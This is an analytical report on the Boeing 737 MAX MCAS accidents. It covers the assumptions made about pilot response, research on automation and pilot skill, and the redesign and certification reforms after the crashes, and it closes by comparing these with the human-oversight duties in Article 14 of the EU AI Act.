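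Pilots at other airlines have misunderstood automation too. In her testimony, Endsley cited a study that listed 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had significant trouble understanding what the automation was doing. This count leaves out flights on which pilots understood the automation and coped, so it does not show how often they fail. But it suggests that designers should expect some crews to misunderstand an unfamiliar system.

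### Could a good crew recover, and will every crew recover?

Much of the dispute comes from confusing whether a good crew could save the aircraft with whether better crews would have made the design safe. One successful recovery is enough to show that a good crew could save it. Flight 043 comes close to showing this, although it had a third pilot in the cockpit, and so does the NTSB's calculation that the Ethiopian crew needed only 11 or 12 more seconds of trimming.

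A designer has to know how often crews will fail, including crews that are tired, new or busy with another problem. Vane failures are common enough that safety depends on how the worst crew in thousands responds, so a successful flight by a good crew is weak evidence that the design is safe. Aerospace America reported in 2019 that some experts considered the accident aircraft recoverable. They may well be right, but that does not make the single-sensor design acceptable.

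The distinction also affects who should act. An airline that finds its pilots trim too briefly should train them better, whatever Boeing did, but Boeing could not use that duty as evidence that every pilot would respond correctly.

### Better crews or a second sensor

A simple calculation shows how much each remedy might achieve. The chance of losing the aircraft in any flight hour is the chance of the fault multiplied by the share of crews that fail to deal with it:

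P(loss) = P(fault) × P(crew fails, given the fault)

Satcom Guru gives a declared vane failure rate of one per 100,000 flight hours, and the FAA assumed that one crew in 100 would fail. Suppose, for illustration, that every vane failure triggers MCAS and every crew that fails loses the aircraft. The chance of a loss is then 1/100,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 10 million per flight hour, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

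The table compares this with crews that are ten times better, and with adding a second vane. The software compares the two vanes' readings and does not activate MCAS when they disagree. The last column assumes 4,800 aircraft each flying 10 hours a day, or 17.5 million hours a year in total.

| Design | Dangerous fault, per flight hour | Crews that fail | Loss of aircraft, per flight hour | Crashes in the fleet |
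|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vane | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | Nearly two a year |
| One vane, crews ten times better | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | One in 6 years |
| Two vanes, 1% of failures affect both | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | One in 57 years |
| Two vanes, completely independent | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in a trillion | One in 57,000 years |

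These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. For one vane, the table gives more crashes than the FAA predicted, probably because not every failed vane reads high. The last row is far too optimistic because the same ice, faulty repair or software error can affect both vanes. The 1% in the third row is a guess at how often that happens. Even so, adding the second vane reduces the risk a hundredfold with the same crews, while making the crews ten times better reduces it only tenfold.

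Crews would match the second vane in the third row only if no more than one in 10,000 failed. Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 would be hard to demonstrate, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Every airline would also have to train every pilot to that standard, whereas Boeing could test a sensor check in a laboratory and install the same software on every aircraft.

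Training can also help with faults that nobody foresaw, an advantage the table leaves out. A second angle-of-attack vane would not have helped the crew that ditched in the Hudson. This is a good reason to train pilots well, but not to leave them to handle a foreseeable fault.

### When the fault also confuses the crew

The multiplication is valid only if the share of crews that fail is measured with the fault that actually occurs. An analyst could easily use a share from a simpler test instead. Suppose, again for illustration, that one crew in 10,000 mishandles a stabilizer that runs away while everything else is normal. Multiplying this share by a rate of one vane failure per 100,000 hours gives one loss per billion hours, just within the limit.

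But the faulty vane reading that triggers MCAS also sets off the stick shaker and makes the displays disagree. If one crew in 10 fails under those conditions, the real loss rate is one in a million, a thousand times the calculated rate. The true share of crews that would fail is unknown, and two crashes are too few to establish it. The calculation mistakenly treats the fault and the crew's failure as independent, when one bad sensor makes both more likely.

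In the cruise control example, suppose the failed speed sensor also feeds the speedometer. The car surges while the speedometer shows a speed that is too low. A driver who would normally brake at once may now hesitate, or even press the accelerator. Tests with a working speedometer would greatly overstate how well drivers protect against this fault.

More than one crew may also have to handle the same fault. Lion Air's engineers left the bad vane in place after flight 043, so a second crew had to deal with it the next morning. If one crew in 100 fails and each fault lasts for two flights, the chance of losing the aircraft to that fault roughly doubles, from 1% to about 2%.

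Training can reduce the share of crews that fail, but it has to address the conditions that make them fail. Pilots who practise only ordinary runaway stabilizers may handle those much better and still be nearly as likely to misread a false MCAS activation. They would need to practise trimming until the control column is light, with the stick shaker going and the airspeed readings disagreeing. With a cross-check between the angle-of-attack vanes, the crew would still face the noise and conflicting displays, but MCAS would not move the stabilizer.

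## Does automation weaken the operators it relies on?

Even well-trained pilots may lose a skill they seldom use, and automation does most of the flying on most flights. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. She argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may become. She thought designers were giving people a job that automation made harder, though she did not want them to abandon automation. Several of her arguments apply closely to the MAX, but others hardly apply.

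### The tasks left over

Bainbridge describes designers who consider operators unreliable and try to eliminate them. But designers make errors too, and these can cause many of a plant's operating problems. Designers also leave operators with whatever tasks could not be automated, often without much thought about how to support the operators in doing them.

Bainbridge describes designers who leave operators the problems that the designers cannot solve. MAX pilots did get the hardest case, a false nose-down command amid conflicting warnings just after take-off, but Boeing knew how to automate the protection by having the software check the second angle-of-attack vane. It left the problem to pilots because the hazard rating allowed it to.

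### Skills and knowledge that fade

Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the feel for how much to do and when. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Someone who has spent years watching a machine may therefore be a novice again when they have to take over. They will probably take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

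Automation can also weaken operators' knowledge, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge thought that operators who received only classroom instruction would not understand or remember much of it. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), Sellen and Horvitz, two Microsoft researchers, raise the same concern about people who hand their work to AI.

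Lack of practice fits the MAX accidents well as an explanation. If a vane fails once in 100,000 flight hours, a pilot who flies 620 hours a year would see the one feeding MCAS fail about once in 160 years. Most pilots would never see that failure in their careers, and the training for the MAX did not cover it.

Skill fading fits the MAX less well, because nobody had told the pilots about MCAS and so they had no knowledge of it to lose. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (Hora de Carvalho, 2024) summarises work by Skraaning and colleagues, who describe the pilots as missing a crucial part of their mental picture of the aircraft. That describes the problem better than skill loss does. Bainbridge wrote that operators should practise general ways of solving problems because nobody can teach them about a system's unknown properties, but Boeing knew how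 MCAS behaved and could have taught pilots about it.

The Lion Air captain does not seem to have lost his manual flying skills either. He kept the aircraft roughly in trim until he handed over control, but he had not diagnosed the fault.

### Watching and taking over

Bainbridge cited experiments published by Mackworth in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Bainbridge thought operators would not monitor a system well after it had worked acceptably for a long time.

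If designers chose a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge's point about monitoring is a poor match for the MAX. MCAS operated only while a pilot was flying by hand, and on Lion Air 610 it first activated within about three minutes of the start of the take-off run. The pilots had no time to become bored, and they weren't monitoring MCAS because they didn't know it existed. They also had plenty of alarms, so Bainbridge's warning that too many flashing red lights will confuse operators is more relevant.

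Speed Trim's reliability may have indirectly made the MCAS failure harder to recognize, because pilots who had seen Speed Trim turn the trim wheel harmlessly on many flights may have been slower to question the wheel's movement when MCAS caused it.

Bainbridge also explained why taking over suddenly is hard. Operators who control a process themselves build a sense of what it is doing and what it will do next. This takes time, so some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. A person who has to act quickly without that preparation can use only minimal information.

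The captains of the two accident flights were already flying, so being unprepared to take over does not explain their difficulties. It may explain the last minute of Lion Air 610, when the first officer, who had been busy with other tasks, took over from the captain and may not have realised how long each correction had to last. He was taking over from a person rather than from automation, but he was just as unprepared.

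### When a person is a reasonable backstop

Bainbridge argues that whether a person should respond to a failure depends largely on how quickly it happens. If the system can safely be left for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening. If it fails within a few seconds and without warning, designers need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

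She suggested that operators could "buy time" in somewhat slower failures with responses they had practised until they were automatic. But operators would need frequent practice in a realistic simulator, and designers would have to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category.

MCAS was in this intermediate group, since each full command took about nine seconds, and Boeing relied on a memorised procedure. That approach met neither condition for the fault that occurred, because the MAX course involved no simulator and the procedure did not describe a runaway that stopped and started again. Bainbridge also wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but this failure looked like an instrument problem to one crew and could be mistaken for normal trim.

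Lisanne Bainbridge called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because operators get little practice on the job when a system rarely needs their help. Boeing did the reverse on the MAX, using pilots' familiarity with a successful older aircraft to justify a two-hour course.

### Accidents that fit better

In June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Atlantic on autopilot when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable airspeed readings, which they had not trained to do. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.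 Much as Bainbridge had described, the pilots had to take over suddenly after hours of monitoring and use a skill they had not practised.

Other crews have also had trouble taking over from automation. Sellen and Horvitz cite China Airlines flight 006 in 1985, a Boeing 747 whose pilot relied on the autopilot after an engine failed, became disoriented and lost control. The aircraft fell 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. On Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501, which Hora de Carvalho also discusses, the captain tried to clear repeated warnings by resetting a flight computer. This disconnected the autopilot, and the crew lost control of an aircraft they were not prepared to fly by hand.

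In all three cases the automation had been flying the plane and the pilots had to take over. The MAX pilots, by contrast, were already flying, and had to work out that an automatic system was moving the stabilizer against them.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how well pilots fly without the usual automation. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, flew in a NASA simulator. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

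The pilots mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Yet without either aid, they missed only one of 48 assigned courses during the arrival. They missed seven of 48 assigned speeds, compared with four on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

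The pilots did worse at navigation, where they had to use older radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which follows a programmed route. Only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Nearly all could still tune the radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what they had to do next.

The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them.

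| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not identify the problem in time to avoid the consequences. All five pilots who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. In the airspeed fault, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half of the 16 pilots went on to trigger the warning between four and 13 times.

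The altimeter fault may be the closest to the MAX, where only one side of the cockpit had correct readings. Roughly a third of these very experienced pilots never compared the two sides, even without a stabilizer pushing the nose down. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in training did no better. Casner and colleagues suspect that such practice covers only a few familiar failures.

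The experiment is weaker evidence that automation caused the problem. It did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who used less automation, so some may never have been good at diagnosis. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session triggered more stall warnings (correlation 0.76), which suggests that passive monitoring lets the skill decay. But poorer pilots may also let their minds wander more. And an airline crew would usually have a working alert system and a colleague who speaks up.

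*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, cites a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study that was less reassuring about hand skills. Thirty experienced American airline pilots flew with basic instruments only and needed a score of 4 out of 5 to meet the FAA's standard. They averaged 3.2 on take-offs and 2.4 on holding patterns, although 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. In a holding pattern, the aircraft circles while it waits and pilots must keep track of their position and timing, so part of the shortfall may come from weakness in the mental skills that Casner's pilots also found difficult.

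Some airlines gave pilots little chance to practise flying by hand. Senior FAA officials told the auditors that pilots use automation about 90% of the time, though nobody had industry-wide data to confirm it. Two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One pilot who conducts official checks said most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" when they are being graded. Only five of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring, though pilots spent most of their time doing it. The FAA had already adopted a rule requiring more manual flying in training, including practice with unreliable airspeed, but American airlines did not have to comply until 2019. The audit did not cover Lion Air or Ethiopian Airlines.

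When pilots stop flying, their knowledge of how the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management system work may be more prone to fade than their other knowledge. *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a report on research from 2022 to 2024, found signs of this among 24 pilots of the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. Eight met the requirements for recent flying, eight had been away for six to 12 months, and eight for 12 to 24 months. The groups are small, and the study measured time away from flying rather than the use of automation. Still, if knowledge of systems that pilots use daily fades this way, a short course on MCAS would probably not have been enough without repeated practice.

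### Has automation made flying safer anyway?

Automation has improved safety overall, as the Office of Inspector General says in the same audit that warns about pilots' skills. This is a strong argument against having pilots fly everything by hand. Autopilots do not tire, and modern navigation systems keep aircraft on much more precise paths.

Accident studies can also make pilots look worse than they are. The auditors cite an NTSB study that found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents, but the NTSB had chosen accidents that involved the crew. Nobody has a comparable count of the faults that crews caught. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers treat variation in how people perform as a liability, although training, procedures and automation often work only because people adapt them. Such adaptation can save an aircraft, but designers can't count on it. The Lion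 Air captain's call for flaps, for example, held off MCAS for a while, but probably by luck.

Automation can make flying safer while making pilots worse at handling the failures that remain, so the overall safety record does not show how well pilots will respond when automation fails. Suppose that pilots of an older aircraft face a dangerous fault once in 1,000 flight hours, and one crew in 1,000 fails to handle it. An aircraft is then lost once in a million hours. Now suppose that automation reduces these faults to one in 100,000 hours, but crews get so little practice that one in 100 fails. The loss rate falls to one in 10 million hours, a tenth of what it was, even though crews are ten times as likely to fail. If the designer still assumes that only one crew in 1,000 will fail, the loss rate in the safety case will be one in 100 million hours, a tenth of the true rate.

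## What did aviation change after the crashes?

During the 20-month grounding, Boeing rewrote the MAX's software so that pilots no longer had to respond quickly to a false MCAS activation. The rules that had let Boeing count on a quick response have changed more slowly, and the strictest reform Congress passed may never have taken effect.

### How the redesigned MCAS works

In the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the binding order that set the terms for the aircraft's return, the agency required new software for the flight control computers. It changed MCAS in three ways:

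1. The software compares the two angle-of-attack vanes, and MCAS needs readings from both before it can activate. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software switches off MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System until the end of the flight, and a warning light tells the crew.
2. When the vanes agree that the angle is high, MCAS moves the stabilizer once. It can't do so again until the angle has come back down, whatever the pilot does with the trim switches.
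3. MCAS stops moving the stabilizer while the elevators still have enough movement left to control the nose. The pilot can fly the aircraft with the column alone, without trimming.

On both accident flights the vanes differed by far more than that for at least a minute before MCAS first activated, so the comparison would almost certainly have switched MCAS off. The other two changes matter if both vanes give the same wrong reading, perhaps because of ice. MCAS would then push the nose down only once, by an amount the pilot could counteract.

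Boeing first focused on when MCAS activated and reset, but the FAA widened the work to the system around it. The two organisations then reviewed the safety analysis and found a very rare computer failure, unrelated to the vanes, that could also cause a runaway stabilizer, which pilots had to stop in time. The same system therefore relied on pilots as a backstop in a second way, which the crashes had not exposed. Boeing added a monitor through which the flight control computers check each other and shut down wrong trim commands.

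Some commenters on the draft order, including families of those who died on Ethiopian 302, objected to the basic design and questioned whether the MAX was safe and met the rules once MCAS had switched itself off. The FAA replied that a system must survive any single failure only if the aircraft can't fly and land safely without it. MCAS makes the column heavier as the aircraft nears a stall, as the handling rules require. Without it, pilots lose that extra weight but can still push the column forward to lower the nose. Similarly, a car maker can let a faulty cruise control switch itself off, because the driver can drive without it.

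I think this is right, although it still relies partly on the crew. A bad vane also corrupts the airspeed reading on its side of the cockpit, and unreliable airspeed readings led the Air France 447 crew to stall. The vane failure that disables MCAS could therefore also make a stall more likely. But the instruments on the other side would still be good, and the pilots would not be fighting the stabilizer while they worked out which side to trust.

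### Checklists, training and maintenance

Boeing also revised or added eight emergency checklists to help crews recognise unwanted stabilizer movement and deal with a failed vane. In September 2020 the FAA and its counterparts from Brazil, Canada and the European Union tested the checklists with airline pilots of varied experience. They found three possible improvements to the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, which the Lion Air first officer had struggled to find, and the FAA simplified that checklist.

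The regulators also concluded that MAX pilots needed special training, including time in a full flight simulator. Boeing had spent years trying to avoid a simulator requirement. The FAA also added MAX topics to pilots' recurrent training.

Other changes made it less likely that a plane would fly with a faulty vane. The vane's repair manual gained a final independent check to catch errors like the one in the Lion Air vane. Before each MAX returned to service, its operator had to test both vanes with a fixture, the kind of equipment that was missing in Denpasar.

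| Change | What it does for the crew |
|---|---|
| Comparison of the two vanes | Removes the need to stop a false activation caused by one bad vane |
| One activation per high reading | Removes the need to keep trimming against repeated commands |
| Limit on stabilizer movement | Lets pilots keep control with the column, however late they trim |
| Computers that check each other | Removes the need for a fast response to a rare computer failure |
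| Working alert when the vanes disagree | Helps pilots recognise the fault |
| Eight new or revised checklists | Help pilots choose the right steps |
| Simulator training | Lets pilots practise them |
| Vane repair check and tests | Make the fault rarer, whatever the crew does |

The first four changes reduce dependence on the crew, and the next three strengthen the crew. The FAA aimed only to avoid depending on a prompt response from pilots, so it still relies on them. If a vane fails, the crew has to work through a checklist, possibly with the stick shaker still going. But they can take several minutes, and Bainbridge was willing to leave people to handle failures that allow that much time.

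Majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported in December 2020 that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If so, those results deserve little weight. Reaction times matter far less for the redesigned MCAS than for the original, however, because the aircraft stays controllable even when the crew is slow.

### What Congress required

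Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a Congressional Research Service report, that the Act reversed Congress's earlier direction. In 2018 lawmakers had told the FAA to streamline certification and make full use of its power to delegate, and the new Act repealed two of the 2018 provisions. Sections 115, 119 and 128 of the new Act deal with what manufacturers assume about pilots.

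Section 115 covers amended certificates, which manufacturers seek when they change an existing type, as Boeing did with the MAX. It directs the FAA to write regulations requiring manufacturers to assess the safety of each significant change using realistic pilot response times, update the assessment after later significant changes, and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it. These duties closely correspond to what went wrong in 2016, when Boeing made MCAS more powerful without updating all the paperwork. However, the FAA decides which changes are significant, and it can only judge changes it knows about.

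Section 128 gave the FAA a year to make sure that operational evaluations of new aircraft use pilots with varying levels of experience from the airlines expected to fly them. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, a status page last updated in November 2024, the agency made this change in late 2021. It applies to the Flight Standardization Board, which helps decide how much training pilots need. The change is useful, but the board's work comes late in the process. The change does not add airline pilots to the simulator tests of the manufacturer's hazard ratings, which on the MAX began years earlier.

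Section 119 went furthest, requiring the FAA to start an expert review within 30 days of the assumptions that it and manufacturers make about pilots' responses. The experts were to consider failures that trigger several conflicting warnings, and differences in pilot training around the world. The FAA would then issue any regulations it judged necessary to carry out their recommendations. From the day after it issued them, it could not certify a new or changed airliner unless the manufacturer had shown that it used realistic pilot response times, supported by test data, analysis or another technical method.

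The bar on certificates therefore depends on regulations, which depend on the review. Congress set a deadline for starting the review but not for finishing it, and let the FAA decide which regulations were necessary. If the FAA issues none, the bar never begins. Abbott (2021), the agency's chief adviser on flight deck human factors, noted in the presentation *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities* that the bar would start only after the regulations. She also said the FAA was starting a literature review on how quickly pilots respond to alerts.

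It is unclear whether the FAA completed the expert review. On its 2024 status page, the agency described new guidance on how crews manage an aircraft's flight path as a step towards some of section 119's requirements, but it mentioned no finished review or resulting regulations. In July 2025, Elias and Tang (2025) still listed the FAA's progress on mandated certification changes among the matters Congress might examine. There was no clear public sign of the regulations by October 2026, so the bar is probably not in force.

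### The 2024 safety rule

The FAA updated its main safety assessment rules with *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a regulation that took effect on 26 September 2024. It mainly concerns latent failures, which nobody detects when they happen. For example, a backup pump might fail silently weeks before the main pump fails. If losing both would be catastrophic, the manufacturer now has to limit the chance of that combination. The rule also applies more consistent criteria across an aircraft's systems. Europe had adopted some of the same changes in 2003.

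The rule would probably not have caught the MCAS problem. Its new limit applies to pairs of failures with a catastrophic result. A single bad vane activated MCAS, and Boeing rated the result major rather than catastrophic because it was counting on the pilots to respond. The NTSB recommendations that the FAA says the rule addresses date from 1999, 2002 and 2014, before the MAX crashes.

The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), is more relevant. It replaced the 1988 circular that the Joint Authorities Technical Review panel had called geriatric. The FAA says it carries out section 115 by emphasising that manufacturers should clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times to them, but manufacturers can show compliance another way. Congress had asked for response times in regulations, but none of the changes in the FAA's overview of the 2024 rule concerns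 them.

Most manufacturers will probably follow the guidance anyway, since they would otherwise have to persuade the FAA to accept a different method. Writing down an assumed response time doesn't make it correct, but it lets other people challenge it. The FAA has also made more use of Technical Advisory Boards, in which specialists from outside a project review its certification. It used one for the MAX's return to service and set up another for the Boeing 777X.

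European regulators addressed the hazard ratings more directly. In 2022 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a memo on human factors in hazard assessments that included a point on how flight crews respond. That year it also proposed changes to its rule on equipment that crews use.

### Did existing guidance already cover the problem?

In 2021 the General Aviation Manufacturers Association asked human factors specialists from aircraft makers and their suppliers to review 12 documents on the MAX, including the NTSB's and the House committee's. In their 2023 report, the specialists found that existing methods or guidance already dealt adequately with many of the recommendations in those documents, and they proposed nothing further on those. They also made 15 recommendations of their own.

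Better compliance with existing rules and instructions could have prevented much of the trouble, and more guidance won't help if companies don't apply it. The rule on equipment for flight crews, 25.1302, already had guidance on testing new systems together with the rest of the cockpit, but Boeing had not applied that rule to MCAS. Boeing also had not always followed its own instructions on designing out hazards.

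But GAMA's report also contains evidence against it. The specialists acknowledged having no guidance on how to validate the assumptions about people in a hazard assessment. They found that manufacturers could assume a "qualified flightcrew" without further guidance on who counts as one. Some of the guidance they relied on was European, and the American circular on hazard assessments was still a draft. The specialists also worked for companies that would have to follow any stricter rules, so their judgement of what was adequate deserves some caution.

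Their first three recommendations address these gaps. They asked industry to develop methods for validating and tracking assumptions about crews, for demonstrating realistic response times, and for choosing pilots who represent the people who will fly the aircraft. Their fourth recommendation was a course to teach human factors specialists how to get involved early in certification. They assigned all four to industry, not to regulators.

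GAMA (2024) has since done some of that work by publishing a method for predicting crew errors. Analysts state their assumptions, break the crew's job into tasks and look for mistakes pilots could make in each one. The method could have prompted someone to ask what happens if a pilot trims for two seconds instead of twelve. It is less likely to show whether one crew in 100 or one in 10,000 will make that mistake.

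### The NTSB's seven recommendations

In September 2019, the NTSB issued recommendations A-19-10 to A-19-16, which asked for changes to the MAX and to how the FAA certifies other aircraft. The FAA made the most visible progress on the MAX. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the FAA's work on MCAS "positive progress" towards one recommendation and considered the proposed pilot procedures "generally consistent with the intent" of another.

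Those comments came before the aircraft returned to service and do not settle the wider recommendations. In 2023, GAMA's specialists still wanted industry to create a method for validating assumptions about pilots, of the kind requested in recommendation A-19-13. Their 2024 publication covers only part of that task.

It is unclear whether the NTSB has since closed any of the seven recommendations, and the FAA's 2024 status page does not list them. As of 2026, a manufacturer developing a new airliner has better guidance on documenting what it expects of pilots than Boeing had in 2012, but there is no sign that the FAA has an established method for testing whether those expectations are correct.

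## Do human oversight rules for AI make the same assumption?

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 14 requires companies to build certain AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The airworthiness standards set a similar condition, but Boeing largely took it for granted that pilots would cope with an MCAS fault. AI companies could make the same assumption about their overseers unless someone checks how well those overseers perform.

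### Which systems the duty covers, and from when

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring or law enforcement. Others are products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

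No company has to comply yet. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for those systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities were all running late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

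Some systems may be exempt for longer. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit before the duty applies, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. MCAS shows the risk of that exception, because Boeing quadrupled the software's low-speed limit in 2016 and kept the same hazard rating.

Article 14 will not apply directly to aircraft, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for civil aviation.

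### What the overseer must be able to do

AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, uses a smart insulin pump as an example. The AI system proposes each dose from the patient's blood readings, and a doctor approves or corrects it before the patient takes it. In the Act's terms, the pump's maker is the provider, a hospital that uses it is the deployer, and the doctor carries out the oversight.

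Under paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

Under paragraph 3, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy. The Act's introductory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override.

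Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which is automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
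- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirmed one false match in 10, two independent people would both do so once in 100. But their errors may not be independent, because the same misleading photograph or close lookalike can fool both. Governments can pass laws that drop this check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and mistakes in those areas can cost people their liberty.

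Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?* that the provider decides on most of the oversight measures but may know little about where people will use the system, and that the Act does not oblige it and the deployer to cooperate before the system goes on the market. They can exchange information later, because providers must monitor their systems once they are on the market. Knowledge was similarly divided on the MAX, since Boeing knew how MCAS worked and the airlines knew their pilots.

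### How Article 14 compares with Boeing's assumptions

| | What Boeing assumed about pilots | What the AI Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | They readily recognise a control input that they did not command | Overseers can detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias | What share of errors they must catch |
| Skill needed | Countering the fault takes no exceptional skill or strength | Overseers can override the output and stop the system safely | How hard an override may be, and who must test it |
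| Time available | They act immediately | Oversight is effective while the system is in use | How quickly overseers must respond, or how long they get for each decision |
| Training | They follow memorised procedures that they learned in training | Deployers choose people with the necessary competence and training | What the training must include, and what score counts as a pass |

The Act is stricter than the old aviation practice in several ways. It requires that overseers be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, so Boeing would find it hard to defend having MCAS removed from the manuals. It also requires a way to stop the system safely, which the cutout switches might not have provided, since they left the Ethiopian crew with an aircraft badly out of trim.

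Article 14 also goes further than aviation guidance by naming automation bias. Aviation guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond appropriately, but Article 14 requires providers to start from the possibility that the overseer will trust the machine too much.

However, the Act sets no response time, no catch rate (the share of a system's errors that the overseer notices and corrects) and no test of either. The four-second assumption for the MAX was poor, but investigators could find it, trace its source and compare it with experiments. If a provider writes only that a trained doctor will review each dose, there is no figure to check.

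AESIA recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. This is sensible for actions that are hard to reverse, but it can leave little time for each one. For example, an official who must approve 200 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Article 14 does not specify whether that is enough, although a regulator could argue that such oversight is not effective.

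The Spanish guide also gives an example that closely resembles the MAX accidents. A physical fault in the device makes the blood readings wrong, so the AI system proposes the wrong dose, and the guide relies on the doctor to stop it. But if the doctor sees only the same false readings, the dose will look right. Like the pilots, the doctor is supposed to catch a sensor fault while relying partly on that sensor. A second sensor or an independent blood test would help more than reminding the doctor about automation bias.

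### When a human review lowers the risk rating

Boeing's hazard rating depended partly on how it expected pilots to respond. The AI Act mostly avoids this problem because a system's risk class depends on its use, not on how well someone will supervise it. Laux and Ruschemeier found an exception in Article 6(3), under which a system on the list of high-risk uses can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of several conditions. One condition covers a system that isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.

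The provider makes this judgement itself, before the system goes on sale. If reviewers rely on the system too much, they influence decisions less than the provider expected, and Article 14 does not apply because the system is not high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before using the exception.

The Act does at least require providers to document the assessment and register the system. The European Parliament and Council kept both duties in the 2026 amendment but simplified the registration. According to the amendment's introductory text, national authorities should be able to request the assessment.

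### The automation-bias clause

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they found little explanation for the choice. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament cited experiments on people's excessive trust in AI and warned that human review isn't always feasible. The final Act does not include that passage.

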